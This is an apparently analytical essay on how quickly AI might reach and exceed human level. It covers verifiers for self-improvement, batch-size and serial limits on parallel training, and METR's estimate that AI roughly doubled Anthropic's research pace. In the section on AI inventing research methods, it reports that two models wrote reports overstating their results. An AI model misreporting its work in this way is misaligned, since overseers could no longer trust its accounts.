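Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is generally stronger when answers are checked more reliably. The best results come from formal verifiers, which can guarantee that an answer is correct, and the worst come from models judging their own work. The survey cites evidence that without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. Nearly all the papers concern improvement against a fixed outside standard, and hardly any concern systems that also change the standard.

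Checking can be expensive as well. Huxiu cites a study in which it accounted for 75 to 94% of the cost of self-improvement.

The checking gap partly supports both sides of the debate about stalling. Self-training can go from nothing to far beyond human level where there is a reliable checker that is easy to run, so many sceptics were wrong to believe it had to stop early. But people have supplied the checker in every case, and many parts of human-level work still lack one. A child gets much of this feedback from other people and the physical world, and although the feedback is slow, it covers almost everything.

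The table compares the clock times with rough estimates of how long people take. The machine times exclude pretraining and the years of research behind each method.

| Domain and program | Starting level | Clock time | Human time | Outside source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Random moves | 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee | About 10 years to professional standard | Rules and final score |
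| Go, AlphaZero | Random moves | 8 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee | About 10 years to professional standard | Rules and final score |
| Chess, AlphaZero | Random moves | 4 hours to pass Stockfish | About 10 years to professional standard; no person has matched Stockfish | Rules and final result |
| Shogi, AlphaZero | Random moves | Under 2 hours to pass Elmo | About 10 years to professional standard | Rules and final result |
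| Competition mathematics, R1-Zero | Pretrained model scoring 15.6% | 198 hours to reach 77.9% | About 17 years from birth, or 1 to 2 years of practice for a well-read student | Known answers and program tests |
| AI research, AIDE² | Working agent with a pretrained model | 8 days for seven improvements | Unknown; the result at least matched an agent tuned by engineers | Scores on hidden tests |

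## How far learning can be spread over parallel copies

AlphaZero learned chess in hours partly because it played thousands of games at the same time. A child can't combine the experience of several lives lived in parallel. A machine that could do so might get from below human level to human level quickly by using many chips, even if none of them were very fast. How much time this would save depends on how much of its learning has to happen in order.

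### Ten copies of an eight-year-old

In a 2021 post about brain-like learners, Byrnes assumed that a machine would go through thirty years of experience in sequence. The writer Gwern Branwen commented that the speed of any one copy hardly mattered, because a developer would run many.

Byrnes turned the disagreement into a thought experiment in which a developer makes ten identical copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Byrnes asks whether the developer could then combine everything the copies learned into one model, and whether that model would be as good as one that had done the ten things in turn.

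Byrnes expected engineers who train neural networks to say that parallel copies can combine what they learn, because these engineers have always combined lessons from many examples. He expected biologists to say that copies can't, because brains never evolved to do it. His post had used the biologists' answer as a worst case, though he did not believe it. Branwen thought that answer had no evidence behind it, because animals can't split and merge, and so couldn't learn in parallel even if their learning algorithm allowed it. He also argued that anyone about to enter a maze full of deadly traps would want to watch as many other people as possible go through it first.

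Byrnes agreed that extra experience would help, but questioned how much time it would save. A pupil has to learn multiplication before exponents, and exponents before the advanced mathematics that uses them. If three copies studied these subjects at the same time, two of them would understand very little. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about parallel learning if the copies merged often and studied subjects that were different enough, such as trucks and baking. He did not know whether it would cut thirty years of experience to fifteen, five or two.

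### Gradient noise

Branwen's argument depends on how neural networks learn. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce its error. Raising a weight may reduce the error on a sentence about trucks but increase it on a recipe. The average gradient over a batch is therefore only an estimate of the gradient for all the data, and the random error in that estimate is called gradient noise. Making the batch four times as large halves the typical size of this noise.

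With a very small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps needed. With a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, and further examples only confirm it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where one case gives way to the other. They estimated the progress from one step as

progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

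where B is the number of examples in the batch. B_noise, the noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the maximum progress. Over a whole training run, this leads to

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps and E the number of examples that a network needs to reach a given level of performance. S approaches its minimum, Smin, as batches get very large, and E approaches its minimum, Emin, as they get very small. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. Training at that size takes 2Smin steps and 2Emin examples.

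If a language model needs at least 10^12 tokens of text and its critical batch size is 10^7 tokens, then Smin, the minimum number of training steps, is 10^5. If each step takes one second, training cannot finish in less than about 28 hours, however much hardware is used.

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Tokens processed | Time at 1 second per step | Relative number of processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
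| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days | 1 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion | 2.3 days | 10 |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion | 31 hours | 100 |
| 1 billion | 101,000 | 101 trillion | 28 hours | 1,000 |

The first tenfold increase in processors makes training 5.5 times as fast. The next makes it only 1.8 times as fast, and the last saves about two and a half hours.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on images, text and games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple network that learned to reproduce pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2. It was generally larger for harder tasks and typically grew tenfold or more during training. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten.

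These results suggest that a machine that is learning many difficult subjects could use a great many examples in parallel, as Branwen expected. But a large critical batch size doesn't guarantee short training, because a harder task also needs more examples in total, and the minimum number of steps depends on the ratio of total examples to critical batch size.

### Newer measurements

For language models, this ratio seems to get worse as training grows, though only slowly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that other researchers had fitted to measurements:

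critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the total number of training tokens. For 10^12 tokens, this gives almost exactly the 10 million in the example above, although the paper applied the formula only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. Ten times as much text would raise the critical batch size about threefold and the number of serial steps about 3.4-fold. A longer education would therefore take longer even with unlimited hardware, but not ten times as long.

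Other measurements suggest that this formula may be too pessimistic. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, it gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens in a run of that length. The best error score changed by at most 0.004 across these sizes, so the paper concluded that even the largest batch was below the critical size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical size at different points during training and found that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The paper also questions whether the noise scale is a good guide to the critical size for language models, and recommends starting with small batches and doubling them as the critical size rises.

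Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the trade-off formula's implication that a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same performance. They tested five models with 122 million to 1 billion weights, keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run, as many developers now do, instead of lowering it gradually. Larger batches needed more data early in training but less later.

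If the result holds for much bigger models, parallel learning late in training takes less computation than the 2018 theory suggests. But the replacement formula proposed by Zhou and colleagues still includes a minimum number of steps. The 28 hours in the example might become 10 or 50, but even unlimited hardware would not bring them close to zero.

### The whole dataset in every batch

Branwen cited an extreme experiment to support his argument. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on 50,000 small pictures. With the usual method, using 128 pictures in each batch, the network reached 95.70% accuracy in 117,000 steps. When every batch contained all 50,000 pictures, it reached 95.68% in 3,000 steps.

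Branwen pointed out that someone with almost unlimited hardware could therefore finish 39 times sooner. This required ten times as many passes through the data. With the ordinary settings and number of passes, the large batches reached only 75% accuracy, so the researchers also had to limit the size of each update and add a penalty that discouraged unstable solutions.

The experiment is also good evidence that some learning has to be serial. Each step used the whole dataset, so a different batch could not have added any information, yet training still took 3,000 steps. A gradient shows only how to improve the network at its current weights. Once the weights change, the best direction usually changes too, so it has to be calculated again.

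### What OpenAI Five did with parallel experience

The pictures in the image experiment stayed the same throughout, but children's experiences change as they become more capable, and so do those of a program that learns by playing. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, mainly by playing against itself. The program trained for 180 days over ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019.

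OpenAI Five is a large-scale example of one answer to Byrnes's question. Up to 1,536 chips each calculated a gradient from different samples of play. The system averaged these gradients, and every chip then made the same change to its copy of the network. The largest batches contained 2.9 million timesteps, or about four and a half days of play. The team ran the games at half their normal speed because this let slightly more than twice as many run at once.

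In early training, a batch eight times as large cut the updates needed to reach the same skill by a factor of 2.5, a worthwhile gain but well below proportional. The team estimated that two months of training would have taken five with the smaller batch. If the 2018 formula applies, the critical batch size at that stage was about 270,000 timesteps, and no batch could have made training more than 3.2 times as fast as it was with the smaller one. These figures are probably too low, because Berner and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size and expected larger batches to help more as training went on. McCandlish and colleagues estimated the noise scale for the full game at 10 million or more.

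Reinforcement learning of language models has similar limits. *Two Clocks* (2026) uses the same formula to infer the critical batch size from how many extra attempts a model needs when its batches are eight times as large. If the model needed twice as many attempts, for example, it would need only a quarter as many updates. The paper also finds that the critical batch size falls as the learning rate rises, so developers cannot treat it as a fixed property of the task.

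Extra copies can be used for purposes other than making batches larger. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) distinguishes the batch size for each update from the number of attempts at each problem and the number of attempts running at once. Ten copies might study ten subjects, try one problem ten times, or keep the chips busy. These uses could save very different amounts of time.

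### Copies that grow apart

OpenAI Five did not face the hardest part of Byrnes's question because its copies never diverged much. They shared one set of weights, which the system updated every few seconds. The copies in Byrnes's question run separately for an hour, and each changes its own weights as it learns.

The simplest way to merge the copies would be to average their weights, but this can fail because a network multiplies weights together as signals pass through its layers. Suppose an output is the product of two weights. One copy has weights of 1 and 6, and another has 6 and 1, so both give the correct answer, 6. Averaging makes both weights 3.5, so the merged network gives 12.25.

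Averaging works much better while the copies are still similar. If one copy has weights of 2 and 3 and the other has 2.1 and 3.1, their outputs are 6 and 6.51. The merged network gives 6.2525, almost exactly halfway between them. This supports Byrnes's condition that the copies would have to merge often. Real networks have billions of weights, so we can't infer from this example how often they would have to merge.

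OpenAI Five provides some indirect evidence about how quickly separation becomes a problem. In an early version of the system, the machines that played the games sent back complete games. By then the network had often changed thousands of times, so the gradients were frequently useless or harmful. In later tests, experience about eight published versions out of date slowed learning significantly, although it was only a few minutes old and the project lasted months. These tests concerned old experience, not averaged weights, but they show that experience useful to one version of a network may not help a later one.

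Developers could pool the copies' experience rather than average their weights, by recording what each copy saw and did and training one central model on all the recordings. The central model could also learn from the copies by distillation. Both methods avoid the problem with averaging, but the central model has to learn the material itself. Parallel copies would make gathering experience faster, but the time needed to learn from it would still depend on the critical batch size.

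People pool knowledge by teaching each other, and copies could do the same. Byrnes did not expect this to help a machine much on the way to human level, because textbooks and recorded lectures already contain most of what the copies could teach.

### Waiting for long attempts

Reinforcement learning has another source of delay. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes training as a repeated loop of attempts, evaluation and updates. If every update needs fresh attempts, each round takes at least as long as those attempts take to finish. Running more copies adds attempts to each round but doesn't shorten it.

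A game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours in OpenAI Five's training system. If each update had waited for a complete two-hour game played by the latest version, the system could have made only 2,160 updates in 180 days. Instead, the copies playing the game sent back 34 seconds of play at a time for training. This was possible partly because the game offers rewards along the way, such as collecting resources, and because the network learned to predict how well a game was going.

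Learning is harder to divide among parallel copies when a task can be judged only at the end. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 10,400 updates in 198 hours, or one every 69 seconds. If each of its attempts had taken a day, as a small research project might, the same number of updates would have taken 28 years, longer than a childhood, however many attempts ran in parallel.

Developers can reduce the wait by letting a model learn from attempts made by slightly older versions of itself. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent could learn from attempts by versions up to five updates old. If five updates can happen during each day-long attempt, the 28 years fall to a little under six. Training can also take far fewer updates. That agent trained for only 50, and its scores rose by 20 percentage points on a test of web research and by 8.8 points on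 a test of software repair. Even at one update per day, 50 updates would take less than two months. But the agent started from a capable pretrained model, and its training improved particular skills rather than giving it a general education.

A long attempt can sometimes be split into short exercises after it is finished. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, train models to revise wrong answers. They considered it "intrinsically serial and prohibitively slow" to generate a new series of revisions for every update, so they did so only once per pass through the training problems. They then turned the wrong answers in each series into separate exercises, in which the model had to correct an answer or judge whether it was right. On a programming test, this beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 6.5 points. The method works because a program can check each revision. Nobody has a similar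 check for the early months of a three-year project, where a good decision may look bad for a long time.

### Problems that resist splitting

Some problems also take many serial steps to solve, however well a machine has learned. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many of the blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each number depends on others, so the player has to follow a long chain of deductions. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard one, but extra processors help only with the easy ones.

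They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They define a problem as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit of simple logic gates whose width grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The circuit's depth, the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence, must also grow no faster than some power of the logarithm of that size. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. They assume, as most theorists do, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial.

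One example is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules turn each row of on-or-off cells into the next. The rules can carry out any computer program, so there is apparently no general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Language models have a related limit because they pass each token through a fixed number of layers. They can get round it by writing out their reasoning, since each new token can build on the ones before.

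Liu and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their argument. The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases that come up in practice may have parallel solutions. An approximate answer from a parallel method may also be good enough, as in weather forecasting, which doesn't require knowing the path of every molecule.

A further objection, which matters more for a machine's childhood, is that the hypothesis is about solving a problem, not about learning to solve problems of that type. A thousand copies can practise on a thousand different Sudoku puzzles at once, even though they can't finish one hard puzzle a thousand times sooner. Long chains of reasoning affect learning mainly by making each attempt longer, as in the day-long projects. And a processor that performs billions of steps per second can get through a chain of a million steps quickly.

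Keiblinger (2025) argues in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* that a network's design creates a more direct conflict between parallel training and ability. Most current language models process all parts of a training text at once, which makes them quick to train. Keiblinger tested such models on short programs in which each instruction could determine whether the next one ran. Their accuracy fell sharply as the programs got longer. A simple network that updated its memory one step at a time could handle considerably longer programs.

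Keiblinger then trained a network of this serial kind on reconstructed programming sessions. Training on longer sequences took proportionally more time, because the network had to process them in order, but it eventually gave better results for the same clock time. A machine that can keep track of months of work may therefore have to give up some of the parallelism that makes today's models fast to train. Written reasoning gives those models some serial ability, but Keiblinger doubts it is enough to follow a long stream of events.

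### The serial share of a childhood

By Amdahl's law, parallel copies alone could fit a twenty-year childhood into one day only if less than 0.014% of it, or under 12 seconds of each day, had to happen in sequence.

Nobody has measured how much of a child's learning has to happen in order, but school mathematics gives a rough idea. A pupil who spends five hours a week on lessons and homework, for 40 weeks a year over 12 years, spends 2,400 hours on mathematics. If a child is awake for 14 hours a day, that is 2.3% of the roughly 102,000 waking hours in twenty years. If mathematics has to be learned in order, and copies can learn everything else in the meantime and merge perfectly, twenty years shrink to 171 days. The share that has to be learned in order is probably larger, because a child has to learn to talk before starting mathematics, though the 2,400 hours could shrink if much of the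 practice is repetition.

Faster serial processing relaxes the requirement. If f is how many times faster than a child the machine takes each serial step, p the share of learning that can run in parallel, and N the number of copies, then

T = 20 years × ((1 − p) + p/N) / f

The table assumes unlimited copies.

| Serial speed-up (f) | Largest serial share for a one-day childhood | Largest serial share for a five-minute childhood | Time if 2.3% is serial |
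|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014% | 0.00005% | 171 days |
| 80 | 1.1% | 0.004% | 2.1 days |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| 7,300 | 100% | 0.35% | 34 minutes |

The speed of a single machine and the speedup from running copies multiply, so neither has to be extreme. A machine that learns 80 times as fast as a child, as in Byrnes's estimate, would get through a twenty-year childhood in three months on its own. With enough copies, it might take two days. Copies don't reduce the total amount of computing, though, so a two-day childhood that takes 10^24 FLOP would still need about 15,000 H100s.

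Copies could also shorten the part of childhood spent in contact with people and physical objects, which faster chips can't shorten. If a machine needed 30,000 hours of such contact, a hundred robots could collect them in less than two weeks, provided it could learn from all the robots. This would work well for learning to handle ordinary objects, but less well for a friendship or an apprenticeship, where what happens in one month depends on the month before.

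### Communication delays

For present-day networks, the delays inside and between chips limit how fast the serial steps can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that training is serial in two ways. Each update has to wait for the last one, and within an update the signals have to pass through the network's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. In their simplified network, each layer requires two large multiplications in each direction. They allow about 9 microseconds for the unavoidable delay in each multiplication, roughly half of it for starting the calculation on a chip and the rest for exchanging data with other chips. The minimum time is therefore

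time per step = 4 × number of layers × 9 microseconds

A network with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. The 10^5 steps in the earlier example could then take six minutes instead of 28 hours. But the machine would have to process each batch of 10 million tokens about 280 times as fast, so it would need at least 280 times as many processors.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that with 2024 technology, a three-month training run would begin to use its chips inefficiently above about 10^28 FLOP and would be impossible above about 10^31. Their formula also gives the shortest possible run for a smaller amount of computing. With their assumptions of 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take at least 27 minutes, however many chips the developer had. If the computing were multiplied by Cotra's factor of 1,000, the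 run would take at least 14 hours.

This limit therefore allows a one-day childhood even at 10^27 FLOP, but rules out a five-minute one even at 10^24 FLOP. Cutting the delays tenfold would reduce the 27 minutes to less than three. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that anything like today's connections could achieve. Networks with fewer, wider layers and learning methods that can use larger batches would also help, though nobody knows how far developers can take either change before the network learns less well.

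## How much machines speed up AI research, and what must still happen in sequence

Even if the hardware is fast enough for an AI to go through its equivalent of a childhood in hours or days, that can't begin until someone has found a learning method that works. Finding one takes research, some of which machines now do. How much sooner this brings AI to human level depends on how much the machines speed up the researchers they work with, and on how many steps must happen in sequence.

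### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The figures covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

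METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the current trend as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

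The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives only 1.4. The Anthropic-only estimate may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

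METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI's own contribution to research now accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

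Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it might help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that either. METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

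Anthropic's own figures give a similar speed-up. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is only weak confirmation, since both estimates depend on data from the same company.

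### Other explanations for the faster pace

A new training method could also have made Anthropic's models improve faster. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by roughly the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the new training later.

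METR partly agrees, since it also attributes some of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI. The two accounts differ over why progress is still fast a year later. Scores plotted over time should follow a steeper straight line after a one-off change of method, but curve upward if help from AI is growing. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

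Much of the rise may also have come in a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models than its earlier Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump with Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. In that case, progress would still have accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

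Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). Grendel1209, an anonymous commenter on the charts, notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and ought to speed up research at OpenAI by a similar amount.

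This is not a strong objection, because research progress depends on more than the number of experiments. A researcher with more help might run the same number but choose them better, make fewer errors in writing them and learn more from each. A shortage of chips would also keep the number from rising, even with more labour. The data therefore suggest that experiments are a bottleneck, but don't show how much progress OpenAI is making from its experiments.

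### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra measures capability in effective compute, as Davidson does, and researchers can improve only the part that comes from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Let m be the new pace of overall progress relative to the old one, and w the share of the old progress that came from algorithms. Then algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

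g = 1 + (m − 1) / w

If the pace of progress doubles, g is 3 when algorithms previously supplied half of the progress and 2.5 when they supplied two-thirds. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, without using this formula, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

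That gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. A multiple in that range would be enough to reach the faster pace, but keeping it up takes a larger one, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply an ever larger multiple. Cotra thinks the figure may be around 10 after several months of rapid progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

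The table applies the same reasoning to other values in METR's range, before any allowance for discoveries getting harder.

| Pace of overall progress | Labour needed if algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | Labour needed if they supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
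| 3 times | 16 times | 25 times |

Because of the squaring, a small error in the pace causes a large error in the estimate of labour. If the true pace is 1.4, AI may have only tripled the researchers' effective labour. If nostalgebraist is right that a new training method caused most of the acceleration, this calculation overstates labour's contribution. The agreement with staff reports is mild support at best, since Cunningham and colleagues had reason to think such reports tend to be too high.

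Thomas Kwa of METR made a separate estimate from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output in every model he tried. For example, if code and all other work mattered equally in a formula like Cotra's, eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate fits a pace of 1.4 better than a pace of 2, although it covers only coding and dates from several months earlier.

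### Faster researchers or more of them

Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She warns against picturing it as nine extra colleagues for each researcher, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. They have to explain things to each other, duplicate work and wait for one another's results. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect however many people it hired. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets a fourfold gain in the same way, as the benefit Anthropic would get if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

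Suppose that multiplying the number of researchers by N speeds up research only as much as making the original researchers √N times faster. Matching a tenfold increase in their speed would then take a hundred times as many people. If the work were harder to divide, so that the speed-up was only the cube root of N, it would take a thousand times as many.

The comparison to a time warp describes only the size of the effect. Much of the help comes from many agents working in parallel, and a researcher who supervises twenty of them still has to read their output at human speed. A time warp would also make experiments seem slower. If a researcher lived through ten days in each calendar day, a one-week training run would feel like ten weeks.

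### Good engineers, poor inventors

Machines do far less well when they have to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

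In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers by human researchers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The sample is small, with one invented method and two research questions, and models have improved since, but the results are compatible with METR's estimate. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An agent that can't choose a promising idea may still save a lot of time for a person who can. If so, most of the current acceleration depends on people working with the models, and a company that left its models to work alone would probably lose much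 of it.

Lifland and colleagues expect this to change soon. They now forecast that AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a date before the end of 2027, while extending the growth in labour that staff report gives mid-2028. METR's assessment had the largest influence on the forecast, so the doubts about that assessment apply to the forecast too. The forecast also assumes that a machine's research judgement will improve about as steadily as its test scores.

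### Under 1% to 100% in eight months

On some tests, machines have gone from far below human level to human level in less than a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a program has to explore unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result.

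That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which can provide help that a plain setup lacks, so part of the score may be due to the people who built it. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 there. The fair comparison is therefore a rise from under 1% to between 70% and 80% in eight months, which is still very fast. The best-known models took longer on the earlier ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

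Eight months is about a thirtieth of a twenty-year childhood, but the two are hardly comparable. Companies with thousands of staff, vast computing resources and AI assistants got from 1% to 100% by replacing one model with the next, not by having a single system improve itself. The models of March already had many abilities that a child takes years to learn. Developers can also concentrate on a test once it is public. The case shows how quickly the whole research effort can close a gap when a computer can score every attempt, the condition that favoured self-training in Go and mathematics.

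### Steps that have to wait

However much labour AI supplies, some research has to happen in sequence. A training run takes time even with unlimited chips, and a model can't help design its successor until it has been trained enough to be useful. If each generation needed at least three months of training, ten generations would take at least two and a half years, even if designing them took no time. Developers can save some of this time by retraining an existing network instead of starting again. The retraining that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, took 198 hours.

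Experiments also have to run in sequence when the result of one determines what is worth trying next. A project with 20 such experiments, each needing a week of thinking and a week of running, would take 40 weeks. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would finish in 22 weeks, and those who thought a thousand times as fast would still need just over 20. A thousand researchers working at ordinary speed might not save any time unless they started later experiments before the earlier results were in.

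Follow-up experiments can start before earlier results are in, but this takes many more experiments. If each experiment can turn out in three ways, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up, running five rounds at once takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments instead of five. Running ten rounds at once takes 29,524. Good judgement can save time without these extra experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment. Small, quick experiments also help, provided their results still hold for large models.

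Insights also depend on earlier insights, though this is harder to see. A researcher often can't ask the next question until the last answer has changed how they think about the problem. Extra copies of the researcher can look for different answers at the same time, but they can't build on an idea that nobody has had yet.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if the recent acceleration means extra labour has already doubled the pace, the strongest claims about bottlenecks are wrong, because they imply that more labour would have made little difference without more chips. A shortage of computing could still slow progress later, which is the version he always found more plausible. The acceleration also doesn't rule out the possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues raise too, that many algorithms help only in larger training runs.

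Today's speed-up can't settle this, because two simple models give the same speed-up for ten times the labour. One is Cotra's square-root rule. The other is Amdahl's law, with 24% of the original research time spent on waiting that more labour can't shorten.

| Research labour | Pace of discovery, square-root rule | Pace of discovery, 24% fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
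| 100 times | 10 times | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.2 times |

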